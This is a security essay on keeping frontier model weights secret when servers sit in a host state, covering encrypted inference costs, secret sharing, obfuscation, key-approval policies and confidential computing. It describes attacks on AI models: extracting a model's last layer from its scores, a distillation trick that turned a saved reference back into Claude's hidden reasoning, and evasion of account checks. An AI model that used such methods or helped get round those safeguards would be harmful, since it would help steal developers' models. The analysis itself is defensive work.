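*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypted weights as one of two common setups, but no one seems to have published timings for a large language model whose weights were encrypted. Related papers cover parts of the problem. *FAME* (2025) describes a chip design for multiplying two encrypted matrices, and *Volley Revolver* (2025) runs image-recognition networks without revealing the input or the weights.

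Encrypting the weights makes each multiplication harder. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (*a*, *b*) with *b* + *a*·*s* ≈ *m*, where *s* is the secret key and *m* the scaled message. A server that knows a weight *w* multiplies both halves by it, and (*w*·*a*, *w*·*b*) is a valid encryption of *w*·*m*. If the weight is encrypted too, as (*a*′, *b*′), the server has to multiply out

(*b* + *a*·*s*)(*b*′ + *a*′·*s*) = *b*·*b*′ + (*a*·*b*′ + *a*′·*b*)·*s* + *a*·*a*′·*s*²

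This takes four products instead of two. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) shows that the result also has three parts instead of two, and that the server needs an auxiliary key to convert it back into a pair. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplication and steps like this conversion often account for most of the computation.

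The server can read the prompt, so in the first layer it multiplies encrypted weights by known numbers. The output of that layer is encrypted. From the second layer on, both the weights and the activations (the intermediate results) are encrypted, so nearly every multiplication is between two encrypted numbers, which takes more computation. The server sends the encrypted answer to the developer, who decrypts it and passes it to the customer.

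The developer has to keep the decryption key. *FHEON* describes a setup in which the user decrypts the result with their own key, but if the weights were encrypted under that key too, a user who worked for the state could decrypt them.

If the developer kept the key at its home office, a state that seized the machines couldn't get readable output from them without the developer's help. The home office would need only enough computing power to decrypt answers. But the weights' secrecy would depend on the same family of mathematical problems as ML-KEM, which people have studied for much less time than AES. A state could store the encrypted weights and wait until someone found a way to solve those problems.

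### Current speeds

Four recent systems run Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. All four encrypt the prompt but leave the weights unencrypted.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Themis, an open-source system, and compare it with their own adaptation of an older system, THOR. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically divides the work among several GPUs. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does too, with more help from the programmer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) focuses on generating tokens after the model has processed the prompt.

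| System | Task with Llama 3 8B | Hardware | Time | What was encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, as adapted by Fan and colleagues | Process 128 tokens | one H100 | 1,651.9 s | Prompt only |
| Themis | Process 128 tokens | one H100 | 366.4 s | Prompt only |
| TurboFHE | Process 128 tokens | one H100 | 94.5 s | Prompt only |
| TurboFHE | Process 128 tokens | eight H100s | 25.3 s | Prompt only |
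| Cerium | Process a prompt | several GPUs | 43 s | Prompt only |
| Cachemir | Generate one token | GPU | under 100 s | Prompt only |

Themis is 4.51 times faster than the adapted THOR, but most of its gain in the weight multiplications comes from a faster way of preparing the plaintext weights, which cut preparation time in one layer from 30.33 seconds to 1.07. This method wouldn't help with weights that arrive encrypted.

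Without encryption, an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds for the same 128 tokens. That is the time it takes to read the model's 16 gigabytes of 16-bit weights at 3.35 terabytes per second, and the GPU can do the arithmetic while it reads. On a single GPU, TurboFHE and Themis are therefore about 19,000 and 73,000 times slower. Das and colleagues similarly put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude. Confidential computing usually slows the model by a few percent.

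Specialized chips wouldn't close the gap. Jayashankar and colleagues report that their GPU system is already within a factor of 4.4 of the best chip designs for homomorphic encryption.

### Scaling up to a frontier model

Judging by the algebra, encrypting the weights would make this take at least twice as long, because four products replace two. Themis's timings give a much higher figure. A step in language models called attention multiplies activations by each other, so it involves two encrypted inputs even when the weights are in the clear. In one layer, Themis took 0.80 seconds for about 134 million of these multiplications and 5.32 seconds for about 28 billion multiplications by plaintext weights, a difference of about 30 times per multiplication. The factor for weights is probably lower, because the matrices in attention have awkward shapes.

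Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, 13 times as many as Llama 3 8B. If Cachemir's time of just under 100 seconds per token grew in proportion, Kimi K3 would take an estimated 22 minutes per token with plaintext weights. With encrypted weights, it would take an estimated 43 minutes to 11 hours per token, so a 500-token answer would take between about two weeks and seven months. More GPUs would help somewhat. TurboFHE ran a little less than four times faster on eight GPUs than on one.

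Kimi K3 also uses different parts of the model, called experts, for different tokens. Running every expert would hide which ones were chosen, but *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this loses the computing savings that lead developers to build such models. Its method instead selects one expert's weights under encryption, which allowed a model 63 times larger to run in only 15.2 times the time. *SecMoE* hides the choice to protect the customer's prompt. A developer who only wants to protect the weights could decrypt each choice on its own computers and tell the server which experts to run. With 60 such layers and a tenth of a second per round trip, this adds 6 seconds per token, which is small compared with 43 minutes.

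Memory may be as big an obstacle as speed. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 8B needs 112 terabytes in the form that homomorphic encryption requires, 7,000 times its normal size. They shrink this about 100-fold by exploiting patterns in the plaintext weights, but encrypted weights look random, so the same method wouldn't work on them. A proportional estimate for Kimi K3 is 39 petabytes, the memory of about 200,000 B200 GPUs, although a less wasteful layout would reduce that a lot.

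One good argument that these estimates are too pessimistic comes from Bae and colleagues, who treat the two halves of a ciphertext as ordinary matrices so that existing, highly optimized software can multiply them. Multiplying two encrypted square matrices then takes only 4 to 12 times as long as multiplying unencrypted ones in double precision. They write that this contradicts the widespread belief that encrypted computing must be orders of magnitude slower.

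A server could get close to square matrices by answering thousands of customers at once. But AI chips are more than ten times slower in double precision than in the short formats that models use, and the figure leaves out bootstrapping and every step other than matrix multiplication. The figure still suggests that much of today's slowness comes from immature methods. If the methods became four times faster every year, a 20,000-fold gap would take about seven years to close. Meanwhile, the largest model in the systems that Das and colleagues surveyed has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, excluding a few systems that they count separately because of trade-offs such as encrypting only part of the work.

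### A server that doesn't follow the rules

Most of this research assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which does the requested computation but tries to learn what it can along the way. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues surveyed, 55 make this assumption, but a host state has no reason to stick to the requested computation.

Jayashankar and colleagues warn that homomorphic encryption doesn't by itself guarantee that the server computed the right thing. The state could therefore return an encrypted weight to the developer instead of an encrypted answer. The developer can't tell the difference before decrypting, so it could decrypt the weight and pass it on to a customer who works for the state.

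The developer can limit the damage by releasing only the chosen token, never the underlying numbers. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that raw decrypted CKKS results can even reveal the secret key. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries 17 bits, enough for one 16-bit weight. At worst, a developer that decrypted 10,000 tokens per second would lose a trillion weights in about three years. At today's speeds it would decrypt far fewer tokens, so the leak becomes serious only if homomorphic encryption becomes practical. By then the developer would also want each answer to come with a proof that the server had computed it correctly, which would take still more computing.

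### Splitting every weight in two

Multi-party computation lets several parties compute together without seeing each other's secrets. It is much faster than homomorphic encryption, at least when the parties are close together.

Suppose one server is at home and the other is in the host state, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 100. The developer splits the weight 3 into two random-looking shares, 58 at home and 45 abroad, which add up to 103 and so leave a remainder of 3. The 45 alone reveals nothing about the weight, because it would fit any weight equally well. To multiply the weight by a known input of 2, each server doubles its share. The home server gets 116, which becomes 16, and the host state's server gets 90. Together they make 106, which becomes 6.

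After the first layer, the input consists of shares too, and neither server can multiply two shared numbers alone. The usual solution uses random numbers prepared in advance. The developer picks *p* = 41 and *q* = 77, calculates *p*·*q* = 57 (again modulo 100), and gives each server a share of all three. The servers then reveal the weight minus *p*, which is 62, and the input minus *q*, which is 25. These values look random because *p* and *q* are. The product is

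57 + 62 × 77 + 25 × 41 + 62 × 25 = 7,406, or 6 modulo 100

Each server can calculate its share of this sum, but only after the servers exchange messages. *p* and *q* can be used only once.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) is a faster, related method that uses two servers with one GPU each. Llama 3.1 8B took 10.6 seconds to process a 64-token input and used up 160 gigabytes of one-time key material. The smaller GPT-Neo took 5.1 seconds for 128 tokens and sent 3.9 gigabytes between the servers. Here too, both servers know the weights by default. The system can work with secret-shared weights, but that would add overhead.

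For a model with 405 billion weights, Das and colleagues project that an older system of this kind would need 188 gigabytes of traffic and 4.9 terabytes of key material per token. At one byte per weight, the model is 405 gigabytes, so the developer would be sending about 12 times the size of its model for every token.

Distance between the computers adds to the delay. A formula that Ma and colleagues use to project delays implies about 1,115 successive exchanges for a single run of BERT-base, a small 12-layer model. In their laboratory, the run takes 1.15 seconds. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometers through a cable and back, so at that distance the waiting alone would take almost two minutes. For a 60-layer model with the same number of exchanges per layer, the wait would be about nine minutes per token. Faster chips wouldn't shorten it.

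Even with no delay, each server, including the one at home, would do at least as much work as one that simply runs the model, because each share of a weight matrix is as big as the matrix. A developer with that much computing power at home could serve customers from there at full speed and leave no weights abroad. Developers go abroad because power and permits are scarce at home, and this method wouldn't reduce the home server's need for either.

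A developer could instead put the shares in two foreign countries that distrust each other. Each state would have only noise unless it cooperated with the other or stole the other's share. If the sites were 5 milliseconds apart, the network delay would fall to about half a minute per token. The developer would need two data centers to do the work of one, and it would be relying on the two governments to keep distrusting each other for as long as the weights are valuable.

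### Keeping some layers at home

Splitting the model by layers takes less computation than using cryptography. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers. The developer could keep the first one and the last two in its own country and run the other 29 unencrypted in the host state. Only 4,096 numbers per token (about 8 kilobytes) pass from one layer to the next, so the connection can easily carry them. Over a long distance, one round trip per token limits each customer to about ten tokens per second, which is usable.

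The state then gets about four fifths of the weights and has to replace the rest, which includes the large tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. It sees every number that enters and leaves its part of the model. As a customer, it also sees the final answers, so it can train new last layers on the inputs and outputs of the missing ones. Training the missing parts this way should take far less computing than training the whole model, and less than copying the model from its answers alone.

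Some schemes also shuffle the weights or activations before sending them abroad. Das and colleagues mention severe attacks on such systems in 2026, including one that recovered weights despite the shuffling and one that reconstructed inputs from a split model's activations.

Keeping more layers on the developer's own machines makes it harder for the state to recover the full model, but the developer then has to do more of the computing itself. Keeping just a few layers might still be worthwhile as a supplement to confidential computing, since a state that broke the server's protection would get an incomplete model. But the developer shouldn't rely on the missing layers to keep the model secret.

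### Programs that hide how they work

Obfuscation would turn the model into a scrambled program that anyone could run without being able to understand how it works. Ideally, someone with the program's code could learn no more from it than from the answers it returns to their questions.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can achieve this for every program. Their argument uses two small programs. Program C returns a secret number if it gets the right password, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on the same password, and reports whether that program returns the secret number.

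Someone who can only send inputs to C and D can't tell C from a program that always returns 0 without guessing the password. But someone who has C's code can give it to D, which will confirm that C contains the secret. This works however thoroughly C has been scrambled, because D only needs to run it. So having the code always reveals something that sending inputs doesn't. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program with the same weakness.

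The proof uses these contrived programs to rule out a general method of obfuscation, but it doesn't show that a language model is impossible to obfuscate. A developer would need a method that works specifically for neural networks, and nobody has one.

Cryptographers have since built a weaker form, called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which one a scrambled program came from. It hides as much as any other way of scrambling a program to the same size could, but nobody knows how much that would hide about a neural network. The known constructions also appear far too slow to run even a small network.

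Even if these problems with obfuscation were solved, the host state could run the model on its own machines for as long as it liked, though it couldn't read the program. Under homomorphic encryption, the answers come out encrypted and the developer can refuse to decrypt them. An obfuscated model gives its answers in plain text, so the state wouldn't need the developer. Obfuscation would offer some protection, because the state would have trouble removing the model's safeguards or training it further, but it wouldn't stop a ministry from gaining a model under national control.

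### Limiting the number of runs

The developer might try to sell a program that stops working after a thousand runs. Software alone can't enforce this limit, because the state can copy the program before the first run and go back to that copy whenever it likes.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed in *One-Time Programs* (2008) that very simple hardware is enough to limit a program to one run. Their device holds two secrets, gives out whichever one the user asks for, and erases the other. The program needs one device for each bit of its input, with one secret standing for 0 and the other for 1. The scrambled program works only with a secret from every device. After the run, the unused secrets are gone, so the state can't try a different input.

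A 128-token prompt at 17 bits per token would use up 2,176 of these devices. Each run also uses up a freshly scrambled copy of the whole computation. With standard methods, that copy would take up very roughly 25 terabytes for one token from an 8-billion-weight model.

The limit holds only if the state can't read both secrets from a device before one disappears. A memory chip that holds two short secrets is much easier to protect than a rack of GPUs, but the state could still attack it in a laboratory.

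## What can the host state take without breaking any protection?

Even if every cipher holds, no chip leaks its secrets and no attestation is false, the host state can still use the model as a customer, give orders to people who have authority over the model, and control the electricity.

### Weights in the answers

A model's answers can reveal a few of its weights exactly. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, using only the interface available to any paying customer.

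The last layer turns a list of internal numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine which token comes next. In Llama 3 8B, 4,096 internal numbers become about 128,000 scores. Since the layer only multiplies and adds, the scores can vary in just 4,096 independent ways. Once a customer has collected 4,096 independent lists of scores, every further list is a combination of those. The customer can therefore learn the model's width by counting the independent lists, which also determine the layer's weights, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

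OpenAI's interface showed scores for only a few top tokens, but customers could raise the score of any token they chose. Researchers raised different tokens into the top few until they had read every token's score. OpenAI and Google restricted these features after the researchers warned them.

The last layer holds about a fifteenth of Llama 3 8B's weights but only about a thousandth of Kimi K2's, and no one seems to have extended the method to earlier layers. The method poses little threat to a developer that returns text without scores.

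### Copying the ability

Distillation trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), without recovering any of the teacher's weights. For each prompt, training adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answer more probable. After enough examples, the student also gives similar answers to new prompts. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

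The student learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its final answers, because the reasoning contains the steps. Developers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary, and distillers try to recover it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, begun in early July 2026, whose operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into stored conversations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but gave no hard evidence.

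Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains how one such trick worked. Claude returned a reference that Anthropic's servers could use later in the conversation to look up the full text of Claude's reasoning. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning.

The numbers have grown quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. The September figures are much higher:

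| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These counts come from the accuser. China's commerce ministry says American officials' accusations of large-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

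If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, Alibaba's campaign collected 151 billion tokens, or about 600 gigabytes of text. That is more than half the size of a one-terabyte model, and a cap on outbound data would not have blocked any of it.

### How good are the copies?

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, says Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023.

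SCSP warns that we can't use benchmark scores to separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese companies' own engineering, so the scores don't establish that distillation alone gets a copier within five points of the original. The advisory also isn't very reliable on details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out early that year, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. In the one ten-day period for which Anthropic breaks down Moonshot's relayed requests, the vast majority went to Opus, a less capable line of models than Fable.

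How good a student model becomes also depends on what its developer starts with. Moonshot already had a strong model, many researchers and the computers to train on. A host state without a comparable laboratory couldn't turn 600 gigabytes of answers into a frontier model on its own. It would take much less work to start from Kimi K3's free weights and train them further on answers about subjects the state cares about, such as its own language and laws.

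Anthropic reports that its safeguards don't carry over to distilled copies, whereas thieves of the original weights would have to remove those safeguards themselves. In its experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects.

### What a host state adds to a customer's access

Chinese companies collected all this from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the barriers they got past, including location blocking, phone verification and live identity checks. Proxy services called transfer stations hide where requests come from, and some agents travel to poor countries to recruit real people for the identity checks. Access through transfer stations can cost 70 to 90 percent less than the official price,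 partly because some stations sell their users' conversations to companies that train models. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

A host state doesn't need these services. Its ministries and universities are legitimate customers, and it issues the identity documents and supervises the phone companies that the developer's checks rely on. Ten thousand accounts held by real civil servants would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. But these advantages mostly save the state trouble and money. If companies in a blocked country can make 151 million exchanges in three months, keeping the servers out of the host state wouldn't prevent distillation.

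The host state's more distinctive advantage is access to other people's conversations. In many ordinary services, the encryption on a customer's connection ends at a machine that the operator runs, and that machine passes the text to the model. A state that commands the operator could copy every prompt and answer there. It wouldn't have to invent prompts or pay for tokens, and the developer would see only requests from real customers.

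End-to-end encryption closes that route if the customer's own computer checks the attestation and then encrypts the prompt for the TEE. The operator carries only ciphertext. But the customer can still read each conversation, so the state can order a customer such as a bank or phone company to keep its conversations and hand them over. The state can also offer its citizens a free app that forwards their questions to the model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot did something similar. Over ten days, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot's customers had meant for Kimi but that Moonshot silently sent to Claude. Moonshot kept at least some of the answers for training.

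End-to-end encryption also makes distillation harder to detect. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that scan requests for extraction attempts. If not even the developer can read the requests, as in Cohere's service, the classifiers have to run inside the TEE and report only their results. The developer also couldn't review suspicious conversations afterwards without giving up some of the customers' privacy.

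None of this gives the state the original weights. Detection and limits on use can make a copy slower and more expensive to produce, and hiding the model's reasoning makes the copy worse. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and turned to models with weaker safeguards. But if a model is useful to the state's citizens, the state can train on its outputs.

### Whoever approves the software

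An attestation report proves which program is running, but the developer's rules determine whether that program gets the key. Suppose the key server accepts version 12 of the loader, and engineers at the developer's local subsidiary are authorized to approve urgent fixes. The state orders them to approve version 13, which has a few extra lines that write the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. The chip measures version 13 correctly and signs a genuine report. The key server finds the measurement on its approved list and sends the key. The state can then copy the weights from the disk without breaking any protection.

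Some developers approve a signer instead of a list of measurements because this makes updates easier. Intel's SGX, for example, can report who signed a program as well as its hash. In such a system, a state that stole the private signing key could sign its own program and use it to obtain the key to the weights. It could also obtain that key with the password of an administrator who can edit the release policy.

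The developer's first defense is to ensure that no one who lives in the host state, works for the operator there or belongs to the local subsidiary can approve software or release keys. A technician who can only replace parts cannot give the state a key or an approval, however hard it presses. Local engineers may still know valuable things about how the model works. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts rated recruiting people and similar non-technical threats as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. The paper covered know-how, which a recruit can pass on in conversation, but the finding also applies to anyone able to approve software, because a recruit can provide a signature just as easily.

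The host state could also pressure the suppliers whose signatures the protection relies on. A chipmaker could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, or sign firmware that switches the protection off. Its root keys are normally outside the host state, but it may have offices, factories or large customers there that give the state leverage. Companies that write operating systems and drivers could add a flaw through an update, much as French police used EncroChat's update servers. The developer chooses which updates go into the measured software, so it can wait and inspect them, but it has much less ability to inspect firmware that only the chipmaker can read.

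### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's dispute with Apple is the best-documented example of a state demanding a change in an encrypted product. Apple's Advanced Data Protection encrypts iCloud data, including backups, with keys that exist only on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data even under a lawful request. In January 2025, the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, which the civil-rights group Liberty (2026) describes as a secret order that compels a company to change its services so that the state can use its investigatory powers. A company that reveals such a notice faces criminal penalties, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*.

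Apple withdrew the feature in Britain the next month and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A court filing showed that the order would have covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In August 2025, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

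The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge in October 2025. Apple then filed a second, against a new notice covering users in Britain, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026). The government argued that even confirming or denying that a notice existed would damage national security. On 19 November 2026, the judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice.

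They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and its content is still secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties aim for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, users outside Britain could still turn the feature on.

Britain got part of what it wanted at home without attacking the encryption. After Apple withdrew the feature, it held the keys to more of its British customers' data and could hand that data over on request. As far as is publicly known, Apple never built the access Britain demanded. An AI developer in Apple's position would have a better option, because it could stop releasing keys and leave no readable weights behind. It would lose its business in the country, and its customers would probably stop trusting that its service will remain available.

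The British power is meant for investigations, and there is no public sign that any government has used such an order to get model weights. The secrecy is the more worrying precedent, because an official body took almost two years to confirm what newspapers had already reported, even though the country has independent courts and the company could afford to keep suing. If a local subsidiary receives a similar order, its staff may be committing a crime by telling headquarters, so the developer should not count on a warning from them.

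### Signers in several countries

The developer can require several people in different countries to approve each release. The method builds on secret sharing, which splits a key so that, for example, any two of three holders can reconstruct it. Suppose the secret is 7. The developer draws a line through height 7 at position 0, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives the three holders the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the 7. One point isn't enough, because a line through it can cross position 0 at any height. Real schemes calculate with remainders, so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret. To require all three holders, the developer uses a parabola instead of a line.

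For signing software, it is better if nobody assembles the full key. Threshold signatures let each holder produce part of a signature, and only the combination is valid. Alternatively, the key server could require three separate signatures out of five.

If each signer has a 10 percent chance of giving in to the state, requiring three of five signers instead of one lowers the chance of failure from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent, assuming the signers act independently. A state that arrests one visiting engineer gets one share, which is useless on its own, and the developer can remove that engineer from the list of signers the same day.

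The signers aren't really independent, though, because they work for the same company. If its management decides to obey an order, because the market is important or because its own government asks it to, all five will probably sign. States can also cooperate, as France and the Netherlands did against EncroChat, so five signers in five allied countries may offer little more protection than one.

Signers can also approve something harmful without knowing it. If each of them builds the program independently from the source code and gets the same hash, they know that nobody tampered with the build, but not whether a line that one engineer added under pressure is dangerous. Finding that out takes careful review by people outside the state's reach, and an urgent security fix leaves little time for it. Requiring more signatures also leaves a known flaw open longer, because the release has to wait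 for signers who are asleep or on vacation.

The key server can also refuse any new version until its hash has been visible to all the signers, or to the public, for a week. This delay makes it hard to carry out an order secretly. Splitting authority among the signers works well against pressure on individuals, but it can't protect the weights if the company decides to hand them over.

### Power cuts, hostages and forced service

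A host state can always stop the model. If it cuts the power, customers lose their service, and the developer loses income and some control of its business. The weights in the GPUs' memory also disappear, which helps keep them secret.

Keeping the machines is similar, as long as their protections hold. The state then has expensive hardware and an encrypted file, and it can offer to return the hardware in exchange for the key. This is more likely to work at a large site. A hundred servers with eight accelerators each, at about $30,000 per accelerator, are worth $24 million. That is less than a third of what RAND says it cost to train GPT-4, so the developer should give up the servers and keep the key. A site with 100,000 accelerators is worth $3 billion, and a developer that owned it might be tempted to hand over the key. Renting the machines from a company that has no power over the keys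 is safer. Detaining employees puts much more pressure on the developer, and no technical measure makes them less valuable to the state as hostages. Splitting authority over the key only means that none of them can deliver it personally.

Forcing the model to keep serving is the hardest case to classify. If the state keeps the power on and shuts the developer out, it can use the model for purposes the developer forbids, such as surveillance of its opponents. The weights stay secret, and any safeguards inside the TEE remain because the state can't change the software there. But the developer can no longer ban accounts or notice a flood of suspicious requests. At 10,000 tokens per second, a hundred servers would take less than two days to produce as much text as the estimate for Alibaba's three-month campaign.

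A key lease limits this, but governments have a good reason to object to leases. In 2026, US export controls cut customers off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the US government lifted the controls at the end of June. Uren observes that such controls probably would have prevented distillation, but only by keeping everyone from using the models. A host state whose hospitals depend on a model can reasonably ask for a guarantee that a decision in Washington won't switch it off overnight. But letting the servers restart without contacting anyone abroad would require keeping the key inside the country.

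A better compromise would be a longer lease, with a built-in limit on how many tokens the loader produces between renewals. Hospitals could get several weeks of normal service while the two governments negotiate, and the state couldn't use those weeks to produce training data at full speed.

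## What do chipmakers, developers and governments claim and rely on?

Companies that sell protection for weights tend to promise more on their product pages than in their manuals. In a developer post, *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, NVIDIA writes that model providers need "cryptographic guarantees that their IP can't be extracted" from machines outside their control, and that confidential computing gives them that assurance. The post says the design doesn't cover application flaws, an operator that refuses to run the model, software-only enclaves, or network and storage security, but it doesn't mention physical attack.

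According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* deployment guide, the protection doesn't cover side channels, physical attack, vulnerable serving software or a compromised key-release administrator. Those are most of the routes a host state would try. The guide does promise to stop an administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory, a thief who copies weights from a disk, and anyone who attaches standard debugging tools. It also says that people with privileged access shouldn't see the weights "through normal platform control", where "normal" limits the claim.

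A third document, NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, describes trust in such a system as "mathematically enforced", but no mathematical proof can show that the key used to sign an attestation report never left the chip.

### What the industry's definition promises

The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). Its 2022 paper, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, says that the people a TEE keeps out could include the infrastructure's owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware".

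The Consortium's stated goal, that attacks shouldn't be "economically or logically viable", is weaker. The Consortium adds that nation states, the attackers considered here, and some academic institutions may weigh this differently from other attackers. TEE.fail's equipment is so cheap that, even after paying a laboratory's staff, a host state would find the attack well worth the money, unless getting caught would do it serious harm.

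The Consortium also counts "bus and cache monitoring" among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should address. That includes WireTap and TEE.fail, which monitor the memory bus with an interposer and which Intel and AMD consider out of scope. The Consortium's paper warns that vendors disagree about some attacks, especially those that bring back old data, as DDRop does. But a developer that read only this paper would expect protection that some of the Consortium's members don't provide.

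Fortanix sells a joint product with NVIDIA for developers that want to run their models on customers' own premises. ElevenLabs, which makes voice models, says the product lets it offer its models to governments, hospitals and banks on their own servers. Fortanix's page says that "No admin, cloud operator, or privileged insider can access the weights." This is a fair claim about an administrator who has only a password, but it is false for one who also has an interposer.

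Other companies have also overlooked the exclusion of physical attacks. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) collects examples. Anthropic wrote in a post about private chats that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks", and Microsoft's marketing discussed TEEs at length without mentioning the exclusion. Cloudflare's claim that AMD's memory encryption protects data on a stolen server is easier to defend, because the memory key is lost when the server is unplugged. Even RAND's security guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a cryptocurrency custodian's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

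### The case for buying it anyway

Most people who might steal weights will never touch the server. They are hackers in other countries, dishonest administrators, or other customers of the same cloud. Confidential computing forces them to find a flaw in the protection or someone in the building to help them, which takes time and makes them more likely to be discovered. It reduces speed by only a few percent, so developers should use it even in countries they trust completely.

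Confidential computing may not protect against the operator of the servers. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology isn't secure enough against "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks". This conclusion is about administrators, whom ANSSI treats separately from attackers with physical access. ANSSI notes that cloud providers often supply part of the software inside a confidential virtual machine, including the firmware that starts it. None of these platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying security products.

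ANSSI recommends confidential computing as an extra layer of security. It advises customers who fear targeted attacks by their provider to find one they trust or use their own physically protected hardware. ANSSI isn't quite neutral, since it also certifies trusted cloud providers. But its conclusion is consistent with published attacks, and it is an agency of the French state, whose police copied EncroChat's servers.

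### Closed models in the Gulf

Developers already run closed models in countries whose governments might want them. The best-documented cases are in the United Arab Emirates.

Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had brought GPUs equivalent to 21,500 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips into the country, and had licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. It was using the GPUs already there to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. That suggests the weights are on machines there, although Microsoft doesn't list the models or explain how it protects the weights.

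Microsoft puts more emphasis on agreements. It says its US export licenses came with strict cybersecurity and national security conditions. A Microsoft executive also spoke of meeting physical security requirements, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). Microsoft has an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with G42, the state-backed UAE AI company in which it invested $1.5 billion. The agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity and physical security. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, written in consultation with their governments. It binds G42 but, as Microsoft describes it, not the UAE's police or intelligence services.

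The largest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42 builds the data center, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to a government statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. G42 probably also owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

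This division of labor matters for the weights because the standard design for confidential computing assumes that the building's owner can be trusted. In Abu Dhabi, American companies run the software, and a company close to the host state will have the building and probably the machines. The five memory attacks also require control of the server's software, so American operation is an obstacle to them as long as nobody who can log in to the hypervisor lives where the state can reach them. American operation doesn't stop a laboratory from measuring a chip's power use or opening its package.

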